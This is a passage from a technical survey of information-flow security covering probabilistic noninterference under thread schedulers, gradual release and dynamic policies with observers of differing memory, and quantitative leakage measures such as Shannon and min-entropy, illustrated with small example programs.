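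> Any two low-equivalent starting states have the same set of possible final low values.

This definition does catch some leaks between threads. Smith and Volpano (1999), in *Confinement Properties for Multi-Threaded Programs*, describe a program like the following, in which `t` starts at 0:

```
Thread A:  (if h = 1 then (while t = 0 do skip)); l := 1; t := 1
Thread B:  (if h = 0 then (while t = 0 do skip)); l := 0; t := 1
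```

If `h` is 1, thread A waits for thread B, so `l` ends as 1. If `h` is 0, thread B waits for thread A, so `l` ends as 0. Each value of `h` allows only one final value of `l`, and the two final values differ, so the program violates the definition.

The first program satisfies it, although the leak is large. Suppose the scheduler tosses a fair coin before each step to choose a thread. The test and each assignment take one step, and `work` takes five.

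- If `h` is 0, thread A needs 2 steps and thread B needs 6. For `l` to end as 1, thread B must take all six of its steps before thread A takes its second. This happens when at least six of the first seven tosses favour thread B, which is true of 8 of the 128 possible sequences, or 6.25%.
- If `h` is 1, thread A needs 12 steps. Thread B now finishes first if at least six of the first 17 tosses favour it, which has a probability of about 92.8%.

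If both secrets are equally likely, an observer who sees one run and guesses that `h` equals `l` is right about 93% of the time. Guessing the majority value of `l` over three runs with the same secret raises this to nearly 99%.

Even a much smaller delay leaks information about `h` if the observer can count results over many runs. When `work` is a single `skip`, `l` ends as 1 with probability 1/2 if `h` is 0 and 13/16 if `h` is 1. The observer learns little from one run, but in 100 runs `l` ends as 1 about 50 times if `h` is 0 and about 81 times if `h` is 1.

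A scheduler that makes no random choices can leak even more. Smith and Volpano consider round-robin scheduling, in which threads take turns of a fixed length. If `work` takes longer than one turn and thread A goes first, `l` always ends up equal to `h`. The possibilistic definition assumes that any thread may run at any step, but a real scheduler rules out some orders of execution, and the orders that remain may depend on the secret. A proof of possibilistic noninterference may therefore no longer hold once someone implements the scheduler.

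The definition can also accept a program that copies its secret. In another of Smith and Volpano's examples, one thread runs `l := h` while another sets `l` to a random number from the same range as `h`. Whatever the secret is, `l` can end with any value in the range. But if there are 100 possible values and the scheduler chooses between the threads with a fair coin, `l` ends as the secret 50.5% of the time and as any other given value only 0.5% of the time.

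### Comparing probabilities

Probabilistic noninterference closes this gap by requiring that

> any two low-equivalent starting states give the same joint probability distribution of final low values.

The distribution must be joint because two low variables that each look random may together reveal a secret, as in the earlier exclusive-or example.

To prove that a program satisfies this definition, Volpano and Smith model the program as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state consists of the values of all the variables and the code that each thread has left to run. If n threads are unfinished, a uniform scheduler picks each one to take the next step with probability 1/n.

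Random scheduling also affects whether a program finishes. If one thread runs `while l = 0 do skip` and another runs `l := 1`, a scheduler that can choose freely might never run the second thread. If a fair coin picks the thread at each step, the program finishes with probability 1, and within four steps with probability 7/8.

Comparing complete distributions directly is hard for a large program, but probabilistic bisimulation reduces the problem to single steps. It sorts the states into groups so that any two states in the same group have the same probability of moving to each group in one step. If two starting states are in the same group, a program started from either has the same probability of being in each group after any number of steps. If all the states in each group also agree on the low variables, probabilistic noninterference follows.

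In *A New Type System for Secure Information Flow*, Smith uses two threads that change only a high variable, `h := h * h` and `h := h + 1`. Starting from `h = 0`, the program always ends with `h = 1`, and its Markov chain has four states. Starting from `h = 1`, it may end with 2 or 4, and the chain has five states. In both chains, the states fall into the same four groups: both threads unfinished, only the first unfinished, only the second unfinished, and both finished. Whatever the initial value of `h`, the program moves from the group with both threads unfinished to each of the groups with one unfinished thread with probability 1/2, and then always to the group with both finished.

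### Running a secret branch in one step

Volpano and Smith secure the first example with a command called `protect`, which runs a piece of code as a single step that no other thread can interrupt. If thread A protects its `if`, it needs two steps and `l` ends as 1 with probability 6.25%, whatever `h` is.

Their type system requires this protection for every branch on a secret. It also forbids `while` loops with high conditions and any `while` loop inside a protected block, because a protected loop that never ended would freeze all other threads. A protected block may repeat code a secret number of times with a `for` loop, which always finishes. Volpano and Smith suggest using such a loop for the exponentiation in RSA, whose duration depends on the private key. The loop would run as one step relative to other threads, although an observer outside the program could still time it.

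The proof treats `protect` as a basic operation of the language, and implementing it is difficult. An obvious attempt uses a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. Russo and Sabelfeld (2006), in *Securing Interaction between Threads and the Scheduler*, argue that this is insecure. The following is a simplified version of their example:

```
Thread A:  lock; (if h > 0 then sleep(100)); unlock;
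           lock; l := 1; unlock
Thread B:  lock; l := 0; unlock
```

Suppose thread A goes first, each turn lasts 70 steps, and threads that are waiting for the lock receive it in order of arrival.

1. If `h` is not positive, thread A finishes within its first turn. Thread B then sets `l` to 0, which is the final value.
2. If `h` is positive, thread A is still asleep and holding the lock when its turn ends. Thread B asks for the lock and joins the queue.
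3. When thread A wakes and releases the lock, thread B is already waiting for it, so thread A has to queue for its second `lock`. Thread B sets `l` to 0, and thread A then sets it to 1.

The lock keeps thread B from writing during the secret branch, but thread B can join the queue during that time, so the final value of `l` still reveals whether `h` is positive.

### Security under every scheduler

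Programmers often don't know which scheduler will run their code, and language designers usually don't specify one. Sabelfeld and Sands (2000), in *Probabilistic Noninterference for Multi-threaded Programs*, therefore define security for any scheduler, including those that make random choices. Their condition is also compositional, which means a program is secure if each thread is secure when checked alone.

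*Noninterfering Schedulers*, by Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow, describes strong security as complete lock-step. Two runs of a thread from low-equivalent states must change the low variables in the same way at every step, create matching threads at the same moments, and finish together. The scheduler then has the same threads to choose from in both runs. As long as it doesn't read the secrets, it makes the same choices with the same probabilities.

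The drawback of strong security is that it forbids a thread's running time from depending on a secret at all. It rejects the thread `while h > 0 do h := h - 1` even though that thread never touches a low variable. Programmers can pad some branches to equal length, but Russo and Sabelfeld warn that padding may make a program much slower or even stop it from finishing. If one branch might loop forever, the padded version of the other branch might too.

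According to Popescu and colleagues, Sabelfeld proved that no weaker condition is both compositional and valid for every scheduler. Anyone who wants to accept more programs has to assume something about the scheduler.

*Flexible Scheduler-Independent Security* (Mantel and Sudbrock, 2010) makes such an assumption. Its condition allows two runs of a thread to stop matching step for step once the thread can no longer change any low variable. The guarantee holds for schedulers that the paper calls robust, including uniform and round-robin ones, but it applies only to programs that terminate and covers only the final low values. Sudbrock (2014) developed a second compositional condition that also covers many schedulers.

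### Types that track running time

Smith's type system, published in 2001, assumes a uniform scheduler that chooses a thread afresh after every step. In return it lets secrets control loops. Each command has one label for the variables it assigns to and another for the data that may affect its running time. Alternatively, its type may record that it takes exactly n steps. The main rule is that

> a command whose running time depends on high variables must not come before an assignment to a low variable in the same thread.

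The program `l := 0; while h > 0 do skip` passes, because nothing follows the loop. The checker rejects the program if the assignment comes after the loop, because another thread could wait and then check whether `l` has changed. It also rejects thread A of the first example, but would accept it if the `if` had an `else` branch with ten `skip` commands, because both branches would then take the same number of steps. A thread that uses only high variables or only low variables always passes.

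Loops need an extra restriction, as in this example:

```
while 1 do
    l := l + 1;
    while h do skip
```

The low assignment comes before the secret loop in the program text, but the outer loop can run the assignment again. If `h` is 0, `l` keeps growing; otherwise it grows only once. A type checker for progress leaks must handle the same problem in the counting loop. Smith admits in a footnote that he did not notice the need for this restriction at first.

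Smith's proof also required an awkward change to the scheduler. Suppose one thread is about to run `l := 1`, and a second thread has finished in one run but still has a `skip` to execute in the other. If finished threads leave the pool, the assignment happens in the next step with probability 1 in the first run and 1/2 in the second. Other threads cannot observe this delay, but a bisimulation that compares single steps treats it as a difference. Smith's scheduler therefore keeps selecting finished threads, which wastes processor time. Popescu and colleagues use a weaker form of bisimulation that ignores steps within the same group of states.

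The uniform scheduler is an essential assumption. Smith later suggested letting threads create new threads inside secret branches, and Russo and Sabelfeld show how this can fail under another scheduler. Suppose two threads run `l := 0` and `l := 1`, and a third creates extra threads only if `h` is positive. Under a uniform scheduler, the two assignments are equally likely to run in either order, however many other threads exist. But another scheduler might run `l := 0` first when there are many threads and `l := 1` first when there are few. The final value of `l` would then reveal whether `h` is positive.

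Choosing a new thread after every step is also expensive. Smith left open whether such a scheduler could perform acceptably.

### Hiding threads from the scheduler

Russo and Sabelfeld let the program tell the scheduler when it is about to use a secret. A thread runs `hide` before a secret branch and `unhide` after it:

```
Thread A:  hide; (if h = 1 then (work; work)); unhide; l := 1
Thread B:  work; l := 0
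```

The scheduler keeps low and high threads in separate pools. `hide` moves thread A to the high pool, and no low thread may run until thread A reaches `unhide`. This suspends thread B immediately, whereas a lock would let it join a queue. Thread A also gives up the rest of its turn at `unhide`, because otherwise the number of steps left in the turn would depend on how long the hidden code took.

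The `hfork` command creates threads that stay in the high pool permanently. They may run at any time, and low threads don't have to wait for them. The type system requires every branch or loop on a secret to run in the high pool and forbids assignments to low variables inside it.

Their example is a program that sells airline tickets. If a purchase takes a passenger's secret mileage above 50,000, the program starts a separate thread to upgrade the passenger to gold status. The main thread then records a public timestamp and prints the ticket. Strong security would reject the program if the upgrade's running time depended on secret data. Here the programmer only has to put `hide` and `unhide` around the test and create the new thread with `hfork`. The example still assumes that the observer has no precise clock, because the test itself may slightly delay the timestamp.

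This method works with any scheduler that follows the rules for the two pools and whose treatment of low threads doesn't depend on high ones. The proof covers schedulers without random choices, but Russo and Sabelfeld expect it to extend to probabilistic ones. They also modified GNU Pth, a threading library, to support `hide` and `unhide`. Russo and Sabelfeld's *Securing Interaction between Threads and the Scheduler in the Presence of Synchronization* extends the approach to programs whose threads wait for one another.

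One leak remains. If hidden code never finishes, no low thread runs again, and an observer can notice that the program has stopped. The security condition permits this leak because it is termination-insensitive.

### Noninterfering schedulers

Popescu and colleagues leave the language unchanged and ask which ordinary schedulers are already safe. They call a thread visible if it will at some point change low data, either itself or through threads it creates. All other threads are invisible. A scheduler is noninterfering if, for every visible thread,

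> the probability that it is the next visible thread to run is the same as if the invisible threads had never existed.

A uniform scheduler satisfies this condition. With two visible and three invisible threads, it chooses each visible thread next with probability 1/5. It may choose invisible threads several times first, but when it chooses a visible one, each of the two has probability 1/2, the same as if there were no invisible threads.

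Ordinary round-robin scheduling also qualifies, but a small change can disqualify it. Suppose the first turn lasts one step, the second two and the third three. Visible thread 1 runs for one step, an invisible thread for two, and then visible thread 2 for two. Thread 2 has one step left in its turn, so it runs next. Without the invisible thread, thread 2 would have had the second turn, which would now be over, so thread 1 would run next.

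The main theorem is that a possibilistically secure program is also probabilistically secure under any noninterfering scheduler. The theorem does not apply to the first example, because Popescu and colleagues use a stricter possibilistic condition than comparing possible outcomes. Two runs of a thread must make the same low changes in step until the thread becomes invisible, which is essentially Mantel and Sudbrock's condition. Thread A fails this condition because, after the test, it is ready to assign to `l` in one run but has ten steps left before the assignment in the other.

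The theorem does cover many server programs. In one example, a main thread repeatedly reads two public inputs and starts three new threads. Two update a public database, while the third updates a private one and takes longer or shorter depending on that database's contents. Strong security rejects this program because of the third thread. Mantel and Sudbrock's guarantee doesn't apply because the program never ends. Popescu and colleagues can prove it secure under both uniform and round-robin scheduling. Existing type systems, including Smith's, can check the condition on the program automatically.

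Their guarantee covers the whole sequence of low states, rather than just the final one, but does not cover the time between changes. Popescu and Hölzl's *Probabilistic Noninterference* (2014) also provides machine-checked proofs for uniform scheduling when the threads make random choices.

### Leaving nothing to chance

Observational determinism requires every run from low-equivalent states to produce the same low observations regardless of scheduling, so an observer cannot learn secrets from how often each result occurs. Zdancewic and Myers enforced it with a type system and an analysis that rules out data races, in which the result depends on which thread reaches a variable first.

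This makes the scheduler irrelevant, but it also rejects harmless programs, such as two threads that run `l := 0` and `l := 1`, where no secret is involved. It is also not compositional, because a new thread that writes to a low variable may introduce a race with an existing one.

The approaches differ on two simple programs that leak nothing to an observer without a clock, provided that the scheduler meets the stated assumption:

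| Approach | Assumption about the scheduler | A loop on a secret, alone in its own thread | `l := 0` in parallel with `l := 1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong security | Does not read secrets | Rejects | Accepts |
| Types that track running time | Uniform | Accepts | Accepts |
| `hide` and `unhide` | Keeps high threads from affecting low ones | Accepts if the thread is marked as high | Accepts |
| Noninterfering schedulers | Noninterfering | Accepts | Accepts |
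| Observational determinism | None | Accepts | Rejects |

Strong security or observational determinism makes sense for code that will run on unknown systems. If the developer controls the scheduler, these stricter conditions reject useful programs for little benefit.

### Checking the probabilities automatically

Type systems reject some secure programs because they never calculate the probabilities. A model checker can do so for a program with a small enough Markov chain. Erika Ábrahám and Borzoo Bonakdarpour introduced a suitable logic, HyperPCTL, in 2018. Earlier probabilistic logics could state that a system reaches a goal with probability at least 0.9, for instance. A HyperPCTL formula can refer to several starting states at once and compare their probabilities, so it can express probabilistic noninterference directly:

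> For all low-equivalent starting states s and s′, and every low value v, the probability of finishing with `l = v` is the same from s as from s′.

For the first example, with five steps of work, the chain has 22 states if `h` is 0 and 92 if `h` is 1. The checker can calculate the two probabilities, 6.25% and 92.8%, exactly and report a violation. It can also accept programs that are secure for reasons a type system would not detect, such as two delays that cancel out.

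Larger programs quickly become impractical to check. A thread with ten steps can be at 11 points, so eight such threads have 11⁸, or about 214 million, combinations of positions before the checker considers any variables. A 32-bit secret adds more than four billion starting states. Practical tools therefore need ways to treat many states as one, such as probabilistic bisimulation.

The result also holds only for the scheduler in the model. In 2020, Ábrahám, Bartocci, Bonakdarpour and Dobe extended HyperPCTL with quantifiers over schedulers. They showed that no algorithm can check every formula if schedulers may make random choices and base their choices on past steps. The problem is decidable for schedulers that do neither, but even round-robin scheduling depends on whose turn was last, so the model must store that in its states.

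Statistical model checking avoids building the chain by running the program many times from each starting state and comparing the frequencies, much as an attacker would. This can expose a large leak quickly, but no finite number of runs can establish that two probabilities are exactly equal. If the probabilities are close to 1/2 and differ by 0.01, it takes about 45,000 runs from each state for the difference to be three times its standard error. A difference of 0.001 requires about 4.5 million. A statistical checker can therefore show only that any difference is probably below a chosen tolerance, a weaker guarantee than probabilistic noninterference.

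## What the observer knows and remembers

Noninterference requires that the observer's knowledge set never shrink, but many useful programs, like the PIN check, have to release some secret information. An auction site publishes the bids when bidding closes. The knowledge set shrinks at each output from which the observer learns something, so a policy can permit learning at some points in a run and forbid it at others.

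### Gradual release

Askarov and Sabelfeld (2007), in *Gradual Release*, let the programmer mark each deliberate release with a `declassify` command. The observer sees every assignment to a low variable and sees the program finish. A program satisfies gradual release if

> every visible event that is not a marked release leaves the knowledge set unchanged.

Suppose `h` is one of 0, 1, 2, 3 and this program runs with `h = 3`:

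```
l1 := declassify(h mod 2);
l2 := l1 + 1;
l3 := h
```

| Event | Marked release? | Secrets still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| `l1 = 1` | Yes | 1, 3 |
| `l2 = 2` | No | 1, 3 |
| `l3 = 3` | No | 3 |

The last assignment violates the definition, because the set shrinks without a marked release. If the last line were `l3 := h mod 2`, the program would be secure, since the observer already knows the parity.

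Following knowledge event by event also exposes a trick that some other definitions miss:

```
h1 := h2;  h2 := 0;
l1 := declassify(h2);
h2 := h1;
l2 := h2
```

The program declassifies `h2` while it holds 0, which reveals nothing, and then restores the secret and copies it into `l2`. A policy that specifies only that the program may release `h2` accepts this program. Gradual release rejects it because the observer learns the secret at the last line, which is not a `declassify`.

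Askarov and Sabelfeld enforce the definition by adding one rule to a Denning-style type checker: `declassify` may assign to a low variable only when pc is low. The rule rejects `if h > 0 then l := declassify(h1)` because a run that ends without the assignment reveals that `h` is not positive, and the end of a program is not marked as a release. For a program without `declassify`, gradual release is equivalent to noninterference.

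Gradual release limits where a program releases information, but not how much. A single `l := declassify(h)` may reveal the whole secret. The definition also accepts `l := declassify(h); l := h`, although the type checker rejects it. The second assignment isn't marked as a release, but it reveals nothing new because the observer is assumed to remember `h` from the first.

### Policies that tighten

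Some policies withdraw permission as well as grant it. Van Delft, Hunt and Sands (2015), in *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies*, give the example of a human-resources employee who needs sensitive data to answer a regulator's request and should lose access afterwards:

```
allow x;   output x;
forbid x;  output 2
```

Here `allow` and `forbid` change the policy, and the observer doesn't see these changes. Let K be the observer's knowledge set, and let P be the set of starting states that the current policy does not let the observer distinguish from the real one. Suppose `x` is 5 and could have been anything from 0 to 7. Then P is {5} while the policy allows `x` and {0, …, 7} while it forbids `x`.

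The obvious condition, that K must contain P after every output, rejects a program for printing a harmless constant. The first output passes because K and P are both {5}. After `output 2`, K is still {5} but P has grown to {0, …, 7}, so K no longer contains P. An observer who remembers everything never becomes less certain, so under this condition any later ban would apply retroactively, and no program could safely use the earlier permission.

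Askarov and Chong (2012), in *Learning is Change in Knowledge*, limit the change in knowledge instead. Each output must satisfy

K after ⊇ (K before) ∩ P.

The observer may rule out a state if the policy permits it or if the observer had already ruled it out. For `output 2`, the condition requires K to contain {5} ∩ {0, …, 7}, which is {5}, so the program passes.

### When less memory is harder to secure against

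Now replace the harmless constant with the secret:

```
allow x;   output x;
forbid x;  output x
```

If a program repeats information after the observer's permission to learn it has ended, whether the program counts as secure depends on what the observer remembers. Askarov and Chong therefore make memory a parameter of their definition. They model the observer as an automaton, a machine whose state changes with each output it sees. The knowledge set then contains every starting state of the program that could have left the observer in its present state of memory.

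Ahmadian and Balliu, in *Dynamic Policies Revisited*, study three kinds of observer:

- A perfect-recall observer remembers every output.
- A bounded-memory observer remembers the last m outputs.
- A forgetful observer loses the values seen before the latest policy change, but remembers how many outputs there were.

With `x = 5`, the film program gives these knowledge sets:

| Point in the run | Perfect recall | Forgetful |
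|---|---|---|
| After the first output | {5} | {5} |
| After the policy change | {5} | {0, …, 7} |
| After the second output | {5} | {5} |
| What K must contain after the second output | {5} | {0, …, 7} |
| Does the program pass? | Yes | No |

The perfect-recall observer learns nothing from the second output, but the forgetful observer learns `x` again, at a time when the policy forbids it. A program that is secure against an observer with more memory may therefore be insecure against one with less.

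Bounded memory can have the same effect. Suppose the program prints `x`, then 0, then `x` again, and the ban takes effect after the first output. The program fails for an observer who remembers only the latest output, because that observer has forgotten the 5 by the time it reappears, but it passes for one who remembers the last two. Without the 0, the program passes even for the observer who remembers one output. Ahmadian and Balliu say in their informal discussion that it fails for this observer, but under their formal definition the observer still remembers the first 5 when the second arrives.

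The earlier result that a proof against a richer view also covers any poorer one does not apply here, because Askarov and Chong's condition also depends on K before the output. Forgetting makes that set larger, so there is more that the next output must not reveal. If the condition required only that K contain P, security against the perfect-recall observer would imply security against the forgetful one, because the forgetful observer's set contains the perfect-recall observer's set in every row of the table.

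The reversal requires some earlier release. If a policy never permits a release, a secure program leaves the perfect-recall observer's knowledge set at its initial size, and forgetting cannot make that set larger.

### Requiring security for every memory

Askarov and Chong respond by requiring the condition to hold for many observers at once. The film program then fails the condition because of the observer who forgets the first showing. They show that ordinary type systems and monitors need little change to enforce security against a broad class of observers.

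Considering every memory also catches leaks through the position of an output, as in this example from van Delft and colleagues:

```
allow x;  output x;
if x > 0 then (output 1; forbid x);
output 2;  output 3
```

The third output is 2 if `x` is positive and 3 otherwise. When `x` is positive, the policy already forbids learning `x` by the time of this output. An observer who remembers only the number of earlier outputs still learns the sign of `x` from the third one, so the program fails.

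But some of the possible memories are absurd. *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (2015) repeats Askarov and Chong's own concern that the full range includes "wilfully stupid" attackers. The human-resources program prints `x` and then 2. Suppose an observer's memory stays blank after a 5, records a 2, and changes permanently to "other" after anything else. With `x = 5`, the memory is blank after the first output, as it was before the program started, so every value of `x` seems possible. After the second output the memory holds a 2, which can happen only if `x` is 2 or 5. The observer has learned something about `x` from a constant, but only because it forgot the 5. Requiring security against this observer would reject a harmless program.

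Van Delft and colleagues remove such cases by letting every observer know how far the program has progressed. In the example, an observer who knows that one output has appeared can work out from a blank memory that the output was 5, so the 2 adds nothing. The researchers can then require security against every remaining memory.

Their type system first determines which initial data each output depends on, without using the policy. A separate step compares those dependencies with the policy in force at each output, so developers can analyse a program once and check it against several policies. The guarantee is progress-insensitive, so it still permits leaks like the one in the counting loop.

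### Rejecting policy changes that come too late

Ahmadian and Balliu argue that the fault in the film program may lie in the policy. If the observer remembers the film, a rule that the observer must not know it is already broken when it takes effect. They illustrate the danger with salaries:

```
allow Alice, Bob;  output (alice + bob) / 2;
forbid Alice;      output bob
```

Suppose Alice earns 40 and Bob earns 60. Eve sees the average, 50, while both employees permit it. Alice then withdraws her permission, and the program prints Bob's salary. Eve can now work out that Alice earns 40.

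Askarov and Chong's condition accepts this program for an observer with perfect recall. Before the last output, K contains every pair of salaries that adds up to 100, and P contains every pair in which Bob earns 60. Only (40, 60) is in both sets, so the condition allows Eve to learn both salaries.

Ahmadian and Balliu return to the simpler condition that K must contain P. They check it after each output to test whether the program is secure, and at each policy change to test whether the new policy is consistent with what the observer already knows. The salary program fails the check when Alice withdraws permission, because the new P includes pairs that Eve has ruled out.

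Ahmadian and Balliu prove that if every policy change is consistent, security against an observer with perfect recall implies security against bounded-memory and forgetful observers, which restores the usual relation between them.

For an observer with perfect recall, the researchers' condition rejects even a program that shows the film once and then displays "No subscription!". The program's outputs are harmless, but the policy is meant to hide something the customer has already seen. The researchers therefore propose replacing P with P ∩ K, which permits what the observer already knows and restricts everything else.

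In the salary example, however, the repaired policy contains only the pair (40, 60), so it permits Eve to learn Alice's salary. Askarov and Chong's condition permits this too, but implicitly. With an explicit repair, an administrator can at least notice that Alice's withdrawal had no effect.

The same reasoning applies when a program publishes the exclusive-or of a secret and a key, withdraws permission for the secret, and then publishes the key. Here the designer may want the repair, because publishing the key is meant to let people read the message.

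Ahmadian and Balliu built DynCoVer, a tool that checks Java programs against all three kinds of observer. It explores every path through a program and passes the resulting conditions to the Z3 solver. The tool gave the expected results on 25 small programs, but it scales poorly. One loop benchmark took 0.7 seconds at size 5 and 198 seconds at size 50.

### Judging each output separately

Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards a General-Purpose Dynamic Information Flow Policy*, do not fix how much the observer remembers. Their definition, Dynamic Release, depends on what the latest output reveals and whether the policy allows a program to repeat old releases. A persistent policy always allows this, unlike a transient one.

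Let L be the set of starting states consistent with the latest output. Roughly, Li and Zhang find L by collecting all the runs that produce the same output at the same point and combining the knowledge sets of those runs. They count only outputs that appear while the policy forbids the secret, because runs may differ in how much they printed while it was public. The condition is

- L ⊇ P for a transient policy, and
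- L ⊇ P ∩ K for a persistent one, where K is the knowledge from all earlier outputs.

One of their examples is a payment system that shows a merchant a card number and must then erase it. If the program overwrites its copy with 0 and prints that, every card number could have led to the latest output, so L contains them all and the program passes. If it prints the copy without overwriting it, L contains only the real number and the program fails. K is the same in both cases, because the merchant saw the number during the payment, so a condition on K alone cannot distinguish the two programs.

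Their example of a persistent policy is a rented book. The reader may keep notes after returning the book but may not read it again. A number from 0 to 7 represents the book, and half that number, rounded down, represents the notes. If the book is 5, the notes are 2 and K is {4, 5}. Printing the notes again after the rental leaves L at {4, 5}, which the policy permits. Printing the book reduces L to {5}, which the policy forbids.

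Li and Zhang tested several definitions on 58 short programs, and only Dynamic Release handled them all correctly. A definition whose observer remembers only the last output was wrong on eight. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers wrote 23 of the programs themselves, labelled all 58 as persistent or transient in advance, and checked hand-written sets of runs rather than the programs directly. *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (2026) still focuses on individual outputs, because erasure requires the observer's uncertainty to increase, while cumulative knowledge sets can only shrink.

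The definitions give different results on the three main examples:

| Definition | Film shown again | "No subscription!" | Bob's salary after Alice withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in knowledge, perfect recall | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Change in knowledge, every memory that counts outputs | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Policy consistency, perfect recall | Rejects the policy change | Rejects the policy change | Rejects the policy change |
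| Ahmadian and Balliu's condition, forgetful | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Dynamic Release, transient | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Dynamic Release, persistent | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

All six reject a program that prints `x` for the first time after the policy has forbidden it, even if the policy allowed this earlier.

### Choosing a memory for a real observer

People can take notes and screenshots, and computers can keep logs, so perfect recall is the safest assumption when judging what an observer can infer. It is the right model for Eve, who needs to remember only one number to work out Alice's salary.

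The forgetful observer describes a rule about access more than a real person. A customer whose subscription has ended may remember the film, but the service shouldn't play it again. Ahmadian and Balliu give the similar case of an employee who leaves a company with copies of its files. The company can stop providing the files even though it can't erase those copies.

Their test on a small social network shows that the result can depend on what the observer remembers. When a user blocks a follower, the program is secure against a forgetful observer, because the follower receives no further posts. For an observer with perfect recall, the tool reports an inconsistent policy, because the follower has already seen some of the posts the new policy is meant to hide. Forwarding a private message to a third user is insecure for every kind of observer, because that user never had permission to read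 it.

Bounded memory is a suitable assumption for a device with a fixed buffer and no other storage, but not for anyone who can copy the outputs elsewhere. The designer has to know the buffer's size, because one more remembered output can change whether a program counts as secure, as the example with the extra 0 shows.

For a system that withdraws access, it makes sense to check against both a forgetful observer and one with perfect recall. The first check shows whether the system keeps releasing data after access is withdrawn, and the second shows whether an observer can combine old outputs with new ones to recover what the withdrawal was supposed to protect.

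## Measuring leakage against an attacker's goal

A knowledge set lists the secrets that remain possible, but not how likely each one is. In the two-thread program where `l` usually ends up equal to `h`, either secret can lead to either result, so the knowledge set is {0, 1} before and after the run. But an observer who starts with even odds and then sees `l = 1` should put the probability that `h` is 1 at about 94%.

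Noninterference is also too coarse for comparing programs that have to leak something. A login check and a program that prints the password both violate it, although the second is worse. Researchers in quantitative information flow try to express the difference as a number, and the right measure depends on what the attacker wants.

### From a table to beliefs

The usual starting point is a table called a channel. It has one row for each secret and one column for each observation, and each entry is the probability of that observation given that secret. Every row adds up to 1. If the program is deterministic, each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

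*Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference* (McIver, Meinicke and Morgan, 2010) gives an example with three boxes. Box 0 holds two black balls, box 1 holds one black and one white, and box 2 holds two white. A program secretly picks a box, draws a ball from it and shows the observer the colour.

| Secret box | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
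| 2 | 1 | 0 |

The table describes only the program. To work out what the observer believes after a draw, we also need a prior. Suppose each box has probability 1/3 and the ball drawn is white.

1. Multiply each entry in the white column by the prior probability of its row. This gives 0, 1/6 and 1/3.
2. Add these up. The total, 1/2, is the probability of seeing white at all.
3. Divide each product by the total. The results are 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

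These are the posterior beliefs. The knowledge set only rules out box 0, while the posterior also shows that box 2 is twice as likely as box 1.

### Two ways to count bits

Shannon entropy measures uncertainty as the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all secrets, where p is each secret's probability. Three equally likely boxes have an entropy of about 1.58 bits, and the posterior after either colour has an entropy of about 0.92 bits. Shannon leakage is the prior entropy minus the average posterior entropy, which is about 0.67 bits here.

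Min-entropy leakage is based on the chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. This chance, called the vulnerability V, is the largest probability in the distribution. It is 1/3 before the draw and 2/3 after it, averaged over the two colours. The leakage is

log₂(V after / V before) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

Yasuoka and Terauchi (2011), in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow*, calculate several measures for the two password programs. With four equally likely passwords, the results are:

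| Measure | Login check, one guess | Program that prints the password |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 0.81 bits | 2 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Reduction in the average number of guesses needed | 0.75 | 1.5 |

All three measures put the programs in the expected order, but their values differ widely for longer passwords. One check of a four-digit PIN has a Shannon leakage of about 0.0015 bits and a min-entropy leakage of one full bit. The full bit means that the check doubles the attacker's chance of naming the PIN, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, though doubling such a small chance may not matter. The attacker succeeds if the checked PIN was right, or if it was wrong and the attacker then picks the right one from the other 9,999.

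### Smith's comparison

By 2009, Shannon leakage was close to a consensus. Geoffrey Smith, who had earlier designed the type system that tracks running time, argued that it says little about whether an attacker can guess the secret. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, reproduces his argument. The secret `h` has 8k bits, where k is at least 2, and all values are equally likely. The names below are only for convenience:

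```
Divisible:  if h mod 8 = 0 then l := h else l := 1
Low bits:   l := the lowest k + 1 bits of h
```

Divisible reveals all 8k bits for one secret in eight. For the rest, the observer learns only that `h` is not divisible by 8, which is worth log₂(8/7), or about 0.193 bits. The average is

(1/8) × 8k + (7/8) × 0.193 ≈ k + 0.169 bits.

Low bits always reveals k + 1 bits. By Shannon leakage, Divisible is therefore slightly safer.

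Divisible is far more dangerous than Low bits when the attacker gets one guess. With Divisible, the attacker learns the secret an eighth of the time. With Low bits, 7k − 1 bits remain completely unknown. For 64-bit secrets, where k is 8, *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) gives the chance of a correct guess as above 1/8 for Divisible and 2⁻⁵⁵, or about one in 36 quadrillion, for Low bits.

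| 64-bit secret | Divisible | Low bits |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | about 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing `h` in one try | just over 1/8 | 2⁻⁵⁵ |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

The average number of guesses needed is also misleading. It is about 7 × 10¹⁸ after Divisible and 1.8 × 10¹⁶ after Low bits, so Divisible again appears safer, by a factor of nearly 400. The seven runs in eight that reveal almost nothing dominate the average, but an attacker who can try many victims will wait for one of the others.

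Smith's single-guess measure also bounds the success of an attacker who can guess several times. With m guesses, the attacker succeeds with probability at most m × V, so V must be fairly large if a practical number of guesses gives a significant chance of success.

Shannon leakage also corresponds to an attacker's goal. McIver and colleagues associate it with an attacker who can repeatedly ask whether the secret is in some chosen set. On 64-bit secrets, this attacker needs just under 56 questions on average after Divisible and 55 after Low bits, so Divisible is slightly safer against such an attacker.

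Smith's ranking also depends on the prior. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) points out that the order reverses if the secret is always one of the values that Divisible does not distinguish, which are those not divisible by 8. Divisible then always prints 1 and reveals nothing, while Low bits still multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing the secret by 448. I think this is a fair warning about priors, but it doesn't make Shannon leakage a good measure of one-guess risk, because Smith's example uses the uniform prior, which is a standard choice.

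### Gain functions

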